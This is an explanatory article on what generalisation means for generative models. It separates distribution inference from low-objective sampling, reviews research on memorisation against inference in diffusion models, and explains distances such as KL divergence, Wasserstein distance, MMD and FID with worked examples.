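# What generalisation means for generative models, and why sampling low-objective solutions is a different task

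## What does a generative model learn, and which two tasks are called generalisation?

A generative model is a computer program fitted to a collection of examples so that it can produce new items of the same kind. Language models produce text, diffusion models produce images, and other families produce audio, computer code, molecules and proteins. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) compares definitions of the technology from Wikipedia, a news article and two textbooks. The same elements recurred: the model needs training data, and its outputs resemble those data but should not simply be copies.

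Researchers say a generative model generalises when it does well beyond its training examples, but they mean different things by "doing well". Some mean that the outputs follow the same probability distribution as the examples. Others mean that the outputs are new and good by some outside measure, perhaps better than any example. The two senses are easy to confuse because both involve going beyond the training data.

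### Distributions, samples and training

There are sixteen strings of four bits, from 0000 to 1111. A probability distribution over them gives each string a number between zero and one, and the sixteen numbers add up to one. A computer also stores images and paragraphs as strings of bits, so a distribution over them works the same way. These strings are much longer, so there are far too many possible ones to list, and nearly all of them are static or gibberish.

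Suppose a process picks, with equal chances, one of the six four-bit strings that contain exactly two ones: 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 and 1100. The data distribution, also called the true distribution, then gives probability 1/6 to each of these strings and zero to the other ten. The six strings with non-zero probability form its support. Now suppose the process runs four times and the draws are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and doesn't depend on the others. If the draws are 0101, 0110, 1010 and 1100, those four strings are the training set.

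In real problems, nobody can write down the data distribution, so a model has only the training set to learn from. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a thesis, treats generalisation as entirely a question about the gap between the training set and the data distribution. This gap is usually very large. Pictures, for example, vary in how many objects they show and in the type, colour, shape and position of each, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of such features. The training set is therefore often exponentially small compared with the distribution's support, as Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*. The assumptions built into the model and its training procedure, called inductive bias, have to fill in the rest.

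The model has adjustable parameters, and each setting of them defines a learned distribution from which its outputs are drawn. A standard way to choose the setting is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that give the training examples the highest average log-probability. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the justification. If the average were taken over the whole data distribution, raising it would be equivalent to lowering the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that averages the log-ratio of true to learned probability. The data distribution is unknown, so the average is taken over the training set instead.

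A trained model generates outputs by sampling from the distribution it has learned. A language model computes probabilities for the next word or word fragment given the text so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. Some kinds of model, such as generative adversarial networks, never compute the probability of a particular output, so their learned distribution is only implicit in what they produce.

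Likelihood on the training set is a poor measure of a generative model. A model that only repeats the four training strings gives each of them probability 1/4, for an average log-probability of about −1.39 in natural logarithms. The true distribution gives each of them only 1/6, for an average of about −1.79, so the copying model scores higher than the true distribution. But the copying model gives 1001 probability zero, so it fails with a log-probability of minus infinity as soon as a fresh draw produces that string. Practitioners therefore set some examples aside as a held-out set and check the model on those.

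### No single error rate

In supervised learning, where a model predicts a label from an input, generalisation has a fairly settled meaning. A spam filter generalises if it makes few mistakes on emails it wasn't trained on, and we can count those mistakes because people have labelled the emails. Theorists had to explain why large neural networks can fit every training label and still do well on new cases, but they agreed on what counted as doing well.

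A generated picture has no correct answer to compare it with. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, note that it is unclear how to measure generalisation here. Fitting the training data perfectly is harmless in a classifier, but it typically makes a generative model reproduce its training examples. Maillard and Goldt worked out the behaviour of very simple linear models exactly and found that even there generalisation involves at least two objectives. One is matching the bulk of the data distribution and the other is recovering the few hidden factors that organise the data, and a model can achieve either without the other.

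Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, divide generalisation differently, into novelty (the outputs are not copies) and fidelity (they are good and distributed like the data). Pure noise has only novelty, and copies of the training data have only fidelity. Marion and Wu also trained diffusion models on small colour photographs and, as a substitute for an error rate, tracked how far the generated images were, as a collection, from the training images and from held-out ones. The two distances stayed almost equal throughout, even as the model went from making new pictures to making copies. This happened because the training and held-out images come from the same distribution, so the two collections lie close together and anything near one is near the other.

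### The two definitions

Generative models have no error rate that fixes the meaning of generalisation, so authors have had to choose a definition. In *Tensor Network Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres (2024) study optimisers that repeatedly fit a generative model to good solutions and sample new candidates from it. In a short comment near the end, they define generalisation as inferring a distribution from iid examples. A model succeeds to the extent that its learned distribution is similar to the one the examples came from. We can call this narrow sense distribution inference.

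Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres do not count low-objective sampling as generalisation. Low-objective sampling means producing outputs with low values under an objective, or cost, which is a function that gives every possible output a number, with lower being better. They accept that people may want this from a generative model, but would rather concede that "not everything one might ask of a generative model is generalization". They think sampling from a distribution without having samples from it is a conceptually unrelated task. They add that it may trade off against generalisation in the narrow sense, so that a model gets better at one by getting worse at the other.

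The view they oppose is that of Gili, Mauri and Perdomo-Ortiz (2023), who wanted a fair way to compare quantum and classical models on practical problems. *Generalization Metrics for Practical Quantum Advantage in Generative Models* says a model generalises when it can "generate new high-scoring diverse solutions for the task of interest", and distinguishes two grades of generalisation. In validity-based generalisation, the outputs are absent from the training set but lie in the support of the data distribution. Quality-based generalisation also requires these new valid outputs to compare well with the training examples on a cost function. The disagreement is about this second grade, because the first is close to distribution inference: a model that has inferred the distribution will naturally produce unseen valid outputs.

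The disagreement is more about what "generalisation" means than about facts. Gili and colleagues state that their definition differs from the one in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what algorithms can learn from limited data. They distinguish an "efficient learner" of the true distribution from an "efficient generator" of novel samples, note that being one doesn't always imply being the other, and recommend evaluating both where possible.

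The narrow sense is older. Tewari traces it to Michael Kearns and colleagues, who extended the theory of learnable classification rules to distributions and counted a learner as successful if the KL divergence between the true distribution and the learned one fell below a chosen threshold. For the wide sense, Gili and colleagues cite, among others, *Evaluating Generalization in GFlowNets for Molecule Design* by Nica et al., which concerns models that propose drug-like molecules. Nica et al. looked for a metric that would predict how well such a model finds "high-scoring diverse candidates".

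Both camps also cite Zhao and colleagues. That paper's wording favours the narrow reading, in which generalisation is the step where an algorithm takes iid data and should return a distribution "close" to the one that generated them. But in their experiments, Zhao and colleagues examined which new combinations of features a model produces, and Gili and colleagues built on those experiments.

Both uses are still current. *Transport Novelty Distance* (2025), on models that generate materials, says that a model generalises when its distribution matches the statistical properties of the true one. *"Train classical, deploy quantum" requires rethinking generalization* (2026) uses both the KL divergence and the share of unseen valid outputs that a model reaches.

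### Two ways of having no data

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "no data", which can mean that the sample happened to miss a point or that the data distribution gives the point almost no probability. The four-bit strings show the difference if each string's objective value is the number it represents in binary, so that 0011 has an objective value of 3 and 1100 has an objective value of 12.

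| Strings | Probability under the data distribution | In the training set? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101, 0110, 1010, 1100 | 1/6 each | Yes | 5, 6, 10, 12 |
| 0011, 1001 | 1/6 each | No (unseen points) | 3, 9 |
| 0000, 0001, 0010 and seven others | 0 | No (region without data) | 0, 1, 2 for the three named |

The strings 0011 and 1001 are unseen points, which are absent from the training set but as probable as the strings in it. The ten strings in the last row form a region without data. All twelve strings are missing from the training set, so a model can separate the two groups only by learning the rule that every training example has two ones.

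Distribution inference penalises errors on the two groups very differently. A model that gives zero probability to 0011 has an infinite KL divergence from the data distribution, however well it does elsewhere. A model that covers all six valid strings evenly but puts a tenth of its probability on the other ten has a divergence of only about 0.11. The model must therefore give some probability to unseen valid strings. Giving a little to the invalid strings raises the divergence only slightly, but giving them more does not improve the fit.

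Real models do generate outputs that the data distribution never produces. When Zhao and colleagues trained image generators on pictures that all contained exactly six dots, the generated pictures contained from four to nine. A picture with eight dots is new, but it is a mistake as distribution inference, because every picture in the data distribution has six.

Low-objective sampling instead ranks the strings by their objective value. The unseen string 0011 is now desirable because its value is lower than that of the best training example, while 1001 is of little interest. The string 0000 has the lowest value of all, but whether it is a good output depends on whether the two-ones rule is part of the problem or only a pattern in the examples. Gili and colleagues treat the rule as part of the problem. Their test case is choosing a portfolio with a fixed number of assets, so a string that breaks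 the rule is invalid. Someone looking for a molecule unlike any known one may have no such rule, and then the best outputs could well lie in the region without data.

A model should generate 0011 under both tasks. In distribution inference, it should do so with probability 1/6. A low-objective sampler should produce 0011 as often as it can, subject to whatever variety the user wants. The four training strings don't show that 0011 is preferable to 1001, so that information has to come from the cost function. Gili and colleagues introduce it by weighting the training data towards low-cost examples, which changes the data distribution.

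### What hangs on the word

Model A of the four-bit strings gives probability 1/6 to each of the six valid strings, and model B outputs 0011 every time. In the narrow sense of generalisation, A is perfect and B is about as bad as a model can be. Judged by objective value, B is much better, because all of its outputs beat the best training example, while only one in six of A's do. Gili and colleagues would mark B down for lack of variety, but in a space of realistic size a model could produce thousands of different low-objective strings and still match the data distribution badly.

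Whether A is judged to generalise can depend on which strings were in the training set, even if its learned distribution stays the same. Suppose the training set had contained all six valid strings. A's distribution would still match the data distribution exactly, so in the narrow sense it would generalise perfectly. According to Gili and colleagues, it could not generalise at all, because there would be no valid strings left to discover, and they describe its behaviour as memorisation. They raise this case as the main discrepancy between the two approaches.

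Which task is called generalisation also determines which experiment counts as evidence. Showing distribution inference requires comparing the learned distribution with the true one, or with new samples from it. Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres could do this directly because their training examples came from a distribution whose formula they had written down. Usually no such formula exists. They accept that the comparison is then hard, and that held-out data are often inadequate for it in high dimensions, but they regard this as a measurement problem that does not change what counts as success. Showing low-objective sampling requires a cost function and a batch of outputs. One can count the new outputs that have a lower cost than the best training example without knowing the data distribution.

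These experiments can rank the same models in opposite orders. When Gardiner and Lopez-Piqueres added noise to the generative model inside an optimiser, the model matched its training distribution less well, but the optimiser often found better solutions. They call the noisy model worse, though someone judging it by the solutions the search found would call it better.

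## When has a model inferred a distribution rather than copied its examples?

In the four-bit example, the model that repeats its four training strings has a higher training likelihood than any other distribution, including the true one. This is because the average log-probability a model assigns to its training examples equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the empirical distribution, which picks one of the training examples at random, and the learned distribution. That divergence is zero only if the two are the same. So if nothing constrains a model and its training succeeds completely, the learned distribution is the empirical distribution, and drawing at random from a file of the training examples would produce the same samples with less computation.

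A diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss also copies its training examples. Training adds random noise to the training images and fits a network to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. The training loss is the average squared error of the estimates, and for a finite training set the estimate that minimises it has an exact formula. Suppose training scales an image by ρ and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Given a noisy image u, the best estimate is a weighted average of the training images, in which image x has a weight proportional to exp(−‖u − ρx‖²/2σ²). With a lot of noise, many training images have similar weights and the estimate is a blur. As σ shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest training image, and generation amounts to looking up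 a neighbour in the training set (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026, *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*).

The exact minimiser of a diffusion model's training loss reproduces the training examples, so a better optimiser would bring the model closer to copying them. Anything the model gets right beyond those examples must come from the difference between the trained network and that minimiser.

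### What keeps a model from the perfect fit

Marion and Wu group the explanations for this gap into three families. The network may be too small to store its training set. The training procedure may never reach the minimiser, because it stops early or takes steps too large to settle into a very narrow minimum. Or the architecture may bias training towards other solutions, for instance because a convolutional network applies the same local operation everywhere in an image. Marion and Wu think each family is partly right and that nobody yet understands well how they interact.

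*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) gives an exact answer for one kind of architectural limit, in which the estimate for each pixel may use only limited information, such as a small square patch of the noisy image around it. The estimate is still a weighted average over training images, but a small noisy patch often fits many images about equally well, and different parts of the output can draw on different images. The model memorises when the mutual information between the patch and the clean image (roughly, how far the patch narrows down which image lies behind it) exceeds the logarithm of the number of training images, because the patch then carries enough information to single out one of them. Below that threshold, which is about 10.8 nats for 50,000 images, several images remain plausible.

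A model can avoid memorisation simply by being weak. Hunt and colleagues compared patch sizes at a single noise level and found that patches 7 pixels wide gave the best results. A model with 15-pixel patches restored a training image perfectly but a test image badly, as one would expect from copying. A model with 5-pixel patches copied nothing but did poorly on both images, because it couldn't use the wider patterns that denoising requires.

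These patch models predict the individual outputs of real networks well early in training, with a squared correlation that peaks at around 0.9. The match then slowly declines, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out other biases from architecture or training.

### From repeated combinations to new ones

Zhao and colleagues had seen a transition from copying to novelty in 2018, before diffusion models became the dominant way to generate images. They used generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, older models that turn random codes into images. One of their datasets consisted of coloured discs with five possible sizes, nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and five proportions of red, which makes about 2,000 combinations. They picked between 10 and 400 combinations at random and built the training images from only those.

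With 10 to 20 combinations in the training set, the models reproduced them almost exactly and produced hardly any others. As the number grew, the models still generated nearly every training combination, but they added more and more new ones. With about 100, they produced a substantial number of new ones. Pictures of three handwritten digits gave the same pattern. Enlarging the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters, or halving or doubling the number of images, barely changed the curves.

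Whether the new combinations count as successes depends on which distribution the models were supposed to learn. If the target is the full set of 2,000 combinations, the models filled in gaps correctly. But Zhao and colleagues drew their images only from the chosen combinations, and used enough of them to represent that narrower distribution accurately. If that distribution is the target, every new combination is an error, and more data did not eliminate these errors. Zhao and colleagues point out that generating new combinations is a problem when some objects really do come only in certain colours. A count of new outputs therefore doesn't show that a model has inferred its data distribution.

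### Two models with no image in common

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) found a test that does not require knowing the true distribution. They shrank the pictures in a dataset of celebrity faces to 80 by 80 pixels, removed duplicates and formed two subsets with no picture in common. They trained one diffusion model on each subset, started both from the same noise image and compared the generated faces.

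With 1 to 100 pictures per subset, each network returned near-copies of its own training pictures, so the two outputs were unrelated. With 1,000, a generated face still resembled one training picture but was partly distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled any picture in either subset. Copying can't explain this, because the networks had no shared picture to copy. Hunt and colleagues found the same agreement early in training on four standard image datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers.

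Kadkhodaie and colleagues use this experiment to define generalisation. A model generalises if its variance is close to zero, meaning that its output hardly depends on which sample of the data it was trained on. They acknowledge that the definition ignores bias, the distance between the true distribution and the one such models converge to. This limitation matters because a program that turned the starting noise into the same static whatever its training data would meet the definition, since two copies trained on different samples would produce identical outputs.

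Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore looked for separate evidence about bias. The generated faces were of high quality, which suggests that the bias is small but doesn't prove it. They also trained networks on artificial images for which the best possible denoising performance is known. The networks came close to that optimum on images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, but fell short on simple discs of varying size and position. Performance also dropped substantially when they scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way, even though the scrambled pictures contain the same information as the originals. The networks' success with faces depends on built-in preferences that happen to suit photographs.

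Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, quantify the idea behind the experiment. Their "model information" measures how much information a generated sample carries about which of several trained models produced it. It is high when the models copy, because one picture is then enough to identify its source, and zero when they have all learned the same distribution. The measure captures only variance, since the error shared by all the models is a separate term in their decomposition. Pai and colleagues trained models of four sizes on between 10 and 100,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The models moved gradually from copying to agreement, over more than a tenfold increase in data, and larger models needed more images to complete the change.

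### How two models can agree and both be wrong

Maillard and Goldt used their linear models to find out what this kind of agreement proves.

Each data point is a list of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The variance is 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + β. That direction is the main latent factor, a hidden influence that moves many of the numbers together, as lighting does in a photograph. The model estimates the covariance matrix (the table of how the numbers vary together) from n examples and adds a small constant σ² to its diagonal. To generate an output, it multiplies the square root of this matrix by a random vector z, which stands in for the starting noise. Maillard and Goldt then track three cosine similarities as n grows. They ignore the sign, so 1 means two vectors lie along the same line and 0 means they are at right angles.

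| Quantity | What it compares | How it changes with data |
|---|---|---|
| m (memorisation) | An output and the training example most similar to it | Falls as n grows, at a rate that does not depend on d |
| q (convergence) | The outputs of two separately trained models given the same z | Rises smoothly once n is comparable to d |
| Q (latent recovery) | The directions of greatest variance in the two models | Stays at 0 until n/d exceeds 1/β², then rises |

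A model with one training example can only reproduce it up to scale, so m starts at 1. When d is very large, m falls roughly as √(2 log n / (n(1 + σ²))). With σ = 0, that gives about 0.30 for a hundred examples and 0.04 for ten thousand, whether the data have a million dimensions or a billion. m falls because each output is a random mix of all the training examples, so it resembles any one of them less as n grows. Copying therefore disappears long before the model has learned much about the distribution. When n is well above a handful but far below d, the outputs are new, but two models trained on different samples produce unrelated outputs.

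Agreement depends on n/d. The true distribution has the same variance in all but one direction, but the estimated variances scatter around 1, more widely when n/d is small. Maillard and Goldt show that q = ⟨√(λ + σ²)⟩² / (1 + σ²), where ⟨·⟩ is the average over the estimated variances λ. When σ = 0, q is about 0.72 for n = d and 0.91 for n = 3d.

The third quantity has a sharp threshold. When β = ½, the main factor has variance 1.5 and all other directions have variance 1. With n = 3d, chance raises the estimated variance in some directions to about 2.5, which hides the main factor. The models can't recover it until n exceeds 4d. At n = 3d their outputs already agree, with q = 0.91, but Q is zero, so the models' highest-variance directions are unrelated to each other and to the true factor. With a stronger factor, β = 4, the threshold is n = d/16, and the models begin to recover the factor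 well before their outputs agree.

Convergence does not reveal this because the main factor is only one of an output's d directions. An error in that factor changes the similarity between two outputs by an amount that shrinks to zero as d grows.

Maillard and Goldt also relate q and Q to distances between the learned and true distributions. The first distance is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the learned distribution, divided by d. It lies between −½ log q and C(1 − q), where C depends only on σ, so it shrinks to zero as q approaches 1. (They add the same σ² to the true covariance here.) Before dividing by d, missing one factor adds only a fixed amount to the divergence, whereas small errors in all the other directions add up to an amount proportional to d. The second is the maximum-sliced distance, which measures the difference along the single direction in which the two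 distributions differ most. Once Q is close to 1, this distance is proportional to √(1 − Q). A model can therefore be close to the true distribution by the first distance but far from it by the second.

These results may not carry over to photographs, where coarse patterns of light and dark have far more variance than fine detail. The leading directions of two models therefore soon match, and Q is high for an uninteresting reason. Maillard and Goldt correct for this by breaking each picture into wave patterns, putting them on the same scale and comparing the leading direction of what remains. The corrected quantity jumps sharply as the training set grows, both in diffusion models they trained on faces and in the images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated. When Maillard and Goldt randomly shifted the wave patterns in the original face pictures, which destroys the correlations between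 them, the corrected quantity stayed near zero while q and Q did not change.

The corrected test still uses only variances and correlations, but real data have structure beyond those. Maillard and Goldt give the example of data that fall into several clusters. If both models have learned only the same few clusters, their outputs can be very close even though the KL divergence from the true distribution is large. They regard the extension to text generators as perhaps the most important open question. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* reports that language models shift sharply from copying to generalisation as the training set grows, and that larger models shift later, but this does not establish which parts of the distribution the models have learned.

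### New outputs that are wrong

Marion and Wu, who require both novelty and fidelity, wanted to track the two during a single training run. A model trained on few images soon copies them, while one trained on many may not start copying within a practical training time. They therefore used between 2,048 and 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. They measured novelty by counting the generated images that a copy-detection network rated as very similar to a training image, and fidelity by using two standard distances between collections of images.

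Marion and Wu expected the distances to fall while the model was learning and to rise once it began to copy. Instead the distances fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. In the middle phase the model had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the target. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because the distances to training and held-out images stayed close to each other. Marion and Wu also checked whether the network was learning to remove different levels of noise at different times, and found no meaningful pattern. They don't know the cause, and they did not see the effect in similar experiments on ImageNet.

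The training time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of training images. Larger networks began to copy sooner but reached better fidelity before that point, so extra capacity wasn't simply harmful. Marion and Wu conclude that we largely know why big diffusion models don't copy: training ends long before they would start. They see what a model learns before then as the remaining question.

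That conclusion depends partly on how one defines the start of copying. Marion and Wu define it as the point when the loss on held-out images separates from the training loss. *Your Discrete Graph Diffusion Model is Secretly Memorizing* (2026) cites earlier work on "biased generalization", in which a model already favours some of its training samples while its test loss is still improving. A model may therefore start to favour its examples before this is visible in the loss.

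Pan and Kern (2026) could test fidelity more strictly in *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* because their data came from simulated universes with known properties. They trained diffusion models on maps of hydrogen gas, generated 64 maps for each of 32 universes held out from training, and estimated the amount of matter in each universe from its generated maps. If the spread of the maps is realistic, an interval that should contain the true value 68% of the time will do so for about 22 of the 32 universes. With maps taken directly from the simulations, it did so for 27.

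A model trained on 64 maps copied them. Its outputs had the right distribution of pixel values and the right strength of pattern at each scale, and its estimates were correct on average. But the 64 maps for a given universe were nearly identical, so the intervals were far too narrow and contained the true value for only 9 universes. With 1,024 training maps, the model no longer copied, but its outputs were worse in some ways. They lacked about a third of the large-scale structure, and the intervals contained the true value for 15 universes. With 4,096 or more maps, the intervals contained it for 24 or 25. Pan and Kern used one set of simulations, one cosmological parameter and one training set of each size, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But Pai and colleagues saw something similar on ImageNet, where models that had just stopped copying produced new but blurred pictures.

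### A loss of zero without copying

The August 2026 theory by Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues distinguishes four easily confused outcomes. A model overfits when its training loss goes to zero. It memorises when its outputs collapse onto the training examples. It generalises on the loss when it also denoises fresh data well. It matches the target when the distribution of its outputs is close to the true one. The theory covers kernel methods, which behave like very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training. It assumes that the number of examples n is comparable to the number of dimensions d.

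Training then goes through three phases. In a time proportional to d, the model learns the covariance of the data, starting with the directions of greatest variance, and its error on fresh data reaches a minimum. If training continues for a time that grows as a higher power of d, the training loss approaches zero because the model adds narrow corrections around each training example. Meanwhile, it loses the covariance it had learned and treats the whole of a fresh noisy input as noise. It becomes the exact minimiser, and returns training examples, only after a time longer than any power of d. Its error on fresh data is then twice what it was in the second phase, because it now returns an unrelated image as well as missing the right one.

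So a model can overfit its loss without memorising anything. The narrow corrections affect only inputs very close to a training example. In high dimensions, a generated image stays nearly at right angles to every example throughout denoising, so it almost never comes near a correction. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for training times up to slightly more than d, which includes the start of overfitting, and expect it to hold for longer.

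A model can avoid copying its training examples and still fail to match the target distribution. In this regime, the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution whatever the data look like. If the data form several separate clusters, the model produces a single cloud with roughly the right spread, even though the kernel method could in principle represent any distribution. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues expect that networks that learn features, or whose architecture suits the data, can avoid this limitation, but their theory doesn't cover such networks. The theory also assumes a separate model is fitted at each noise level, whereas practical systems use one network for all levels.

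Even when the target is Gaussian, a lower loss on fresh data doesn't guarantee a more accurate distribution. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues compared several rules for when to stop training at each noise level, in a calculation with 720 dimensions and 800 examples. One rule gave the lowest possible loss on fresh data, but when they ended the generation process a little early, another rule produced a distribution with a slightly smaller KL divergence from the true one.

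## How is similarity between the learned and true distributions measured?

Suppose a process has four possible outcomes, at positions 1 to 4 on a line, with true probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01. Model A has learned 0.5, 0.31, 0.19 and 0, which is almost exactly right, but it never produces the fourth outcome. Model B has learned 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so it can produce every outcome but produces the fourth ten times as often as it should. Most standard measures put A closer to the truth. But the KL divergence, which maximum likelihood training minimises, puts A infinitely far away and B fairly close.

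| Measure | Model A | Model B | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.10 | A |
| KL divergence (nats) | infinite | 0.079 | B |
| Reverse KL divergence (nats) | 0.010 | 0.151 | A |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.02 | 0.29 | A |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (Gaussian kernel, width 1) | 0.013 | 0.137 | A |

### What each distance penalises

The total variation distance between the true distribution P and the learned distribution Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, where an event is a set of outcomes. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. For model B, one event with the largest difference is "outcome 3 or 4", which has a true probability of 0.20 and a learned probability of 0.30, so the distance is 0.10. A learned probability that is 0.01 too low adds as much to the distance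 as one that is 0.01 too high, regardless of the outcome.

The KL divergence is KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It averages over the true distribution P, so it most heavily penalises a model for giving little or no probability to outcomes that occur. Model A's fourth term is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0), which is infinite even though the outcome occurs only once in a hundred draws. If A moved 0.001 of its probability from outcome 2 to outcome 4, its divergence would drop from infinity to about 0.014, well below B's. Model B produces outcome 4 too often, but that makes its fourth term slightly negative. Its divergence is positive because it took that extra probability from outcome 1.

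The reverse KL divergence, KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)), averages over the model's own outputs, so it penalises outputs that are unlikely under the true distribution. It is infinite if the model produces something that the true distribution never does. It penalises a model only lightly for missing a mode (a cluster of common outcomes). A model that produced outcome 1 every time would have a reverse divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, while its ordinary KL divergence would be infinite.

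The Wasserstein distance, unlike either divergence, takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. If the two distributions are piles of earth, it is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Formally, W(P, Q) is the minimum average of ‖x − y‖ over all ways of pairing draws x from P with draws y from Q. Turning the true distribution into model A means moving 0.01 of the probability from position 4 to position 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.02. If A had put that 0.01 on position 1 instead, the Wasserstein distance would have been 0.03, but the total variation distance would still have been 0.01.

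The Wasserstein distance takes a lot of computation in many dimensions, so researchers often project both sets of samples onto random lines, compute the distance along each line by sorting, and average the results. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, point out that this sliced version can miss differences that lie in only a few directions, because nearly all random lines are almost at right angles to them. The maximum-sliced distance, which Maillard and Goldt related to recovery of the main latent factor, uses only the line with the largest distance.

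Total variation and Wasserstein distance are both integral probability metrics. Each uses a class F of test functions, which assign a number to every outcome. The distance is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, or the maximum over f in F of |E_P f − E_Q f|. If f can be any function with values between 0 and 1, the metric is the total variation distance. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) allows values from −1 to 1, which doubles it. If f can take any values but may not differ between two outcomes by more than the distance between them, the metric is the Wasserstein distance. In the four-outcome case, the position itself gives the largest difference. Its average is 1.71 under the truth, 1.69 under A and 2.00 under B, which gives the 0.02 and 0.29 in the table.

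The KL divergence is not an integral probability metric. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that total variation is the only non-trivial distance shared by the integral probability metrics and the family of divergences that includes KL. The difference is clearest when two distributions don't overlap. The KL divergence is then infinite however close they are, while the Wasserstein distance shrinks as they approach each other.

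The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is an integral probability metric whose test functions come from a kernel k(x, y), a formula for how similar two items are. Its square is

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. This is the average similarity within the real data, plus the average similarity within the model's outputs, minus twice the average similarity between them. With m real examples and n generated ones, a standard estimate replaces each expectation by an average over pairs, leaving out the pairing of an item with itself:

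[1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).

The estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average at any sample size. The kernel determines which differences MMD penalises. If k(x, y) is the product xy, only the two means matter. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, but the user has to choose the width σ. For continuous data, a very small σ makes every item similar only to itself, and a very large one makes all items equally similar. In both cases MMD approaches zero however different the distributions are.

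### Distances in the feature space of a network

For photographs, researchers have only a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly because, as Bischoff and colleagues note, a white dog and a black dog would be far apart in pixel distance. Instead, researchers usually pass every picture through a network already trained to recognise objects and compare the features it computes.

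The best-known score of this kind is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), named after the Inception network, which turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. FID summarises the real features by their mean μ_r and covariance matrix Σ_r, and the generated features by μ_g and Σ_g. It then computes

‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^{1/2} Σ_g Σ_r^{1/2})^{1/2}),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. This is the squared Wasserstein distance, with squared distance as the cost, between two Gaussians that have those means and covariances. With a single feature it reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The same formula with other networks gives scores for video, audio and protein structures, and *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) uses a version for particle physics.

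FID can be zero for two different distributions because it compares only their means and covariances. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two different pentagons of points with the same mean and covariance.

FID can also get worse when the pictures get better. When the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes more denoising steps, its pictures score higher on an automatic measure of quality, but their FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, rises. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) splits FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. Two thirds of the increase lay along one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single object. The extra steps moved the outputs further towards simple compositions, while COCO contains many cluttered scenes. The higher FID correctly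 reflected a greater distance from COCO, but FID doesn't measure how good each picture is.

A third problem is that FID is too high on average when the sample is small. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that for Gaussian features the bias can be of order d²/n, with d features and n generated images. For Inception features d² is about 4.2 million, while n is usually 50,000. Vashist and colleagues showed the effect by scoring real ImageNet photographs, as if a model had generated them, against the full training set of 1.2 million. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. These scores fall almost exactly as 1/n, since each score times its n is between 41,000 and 43,000. Nearly all of each score is therefore sampling error.

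The bias also differs between models, so comparing them at the same sample size does not fully correct for it. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that the bias can reverse the models' ranking. A common correction computes FID at two sample sizes and extrapolates. It doubles the score from two thirds of the images and subtracts the score from the remaining third, which cancels the part of the bias proportional to 1/n. Chen and colleagues extend this to higher-order terms and add an estimator whose error shrinks at the fastest rate any method can achieve.

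A program that drew at random from 50,000 ImageNet training photographs would get an FID of about 0.85, a score people would normally take as a sign of an excellent generative model. FID against the training set therefore can't distinguish inferring the distribution from memorising the training data.

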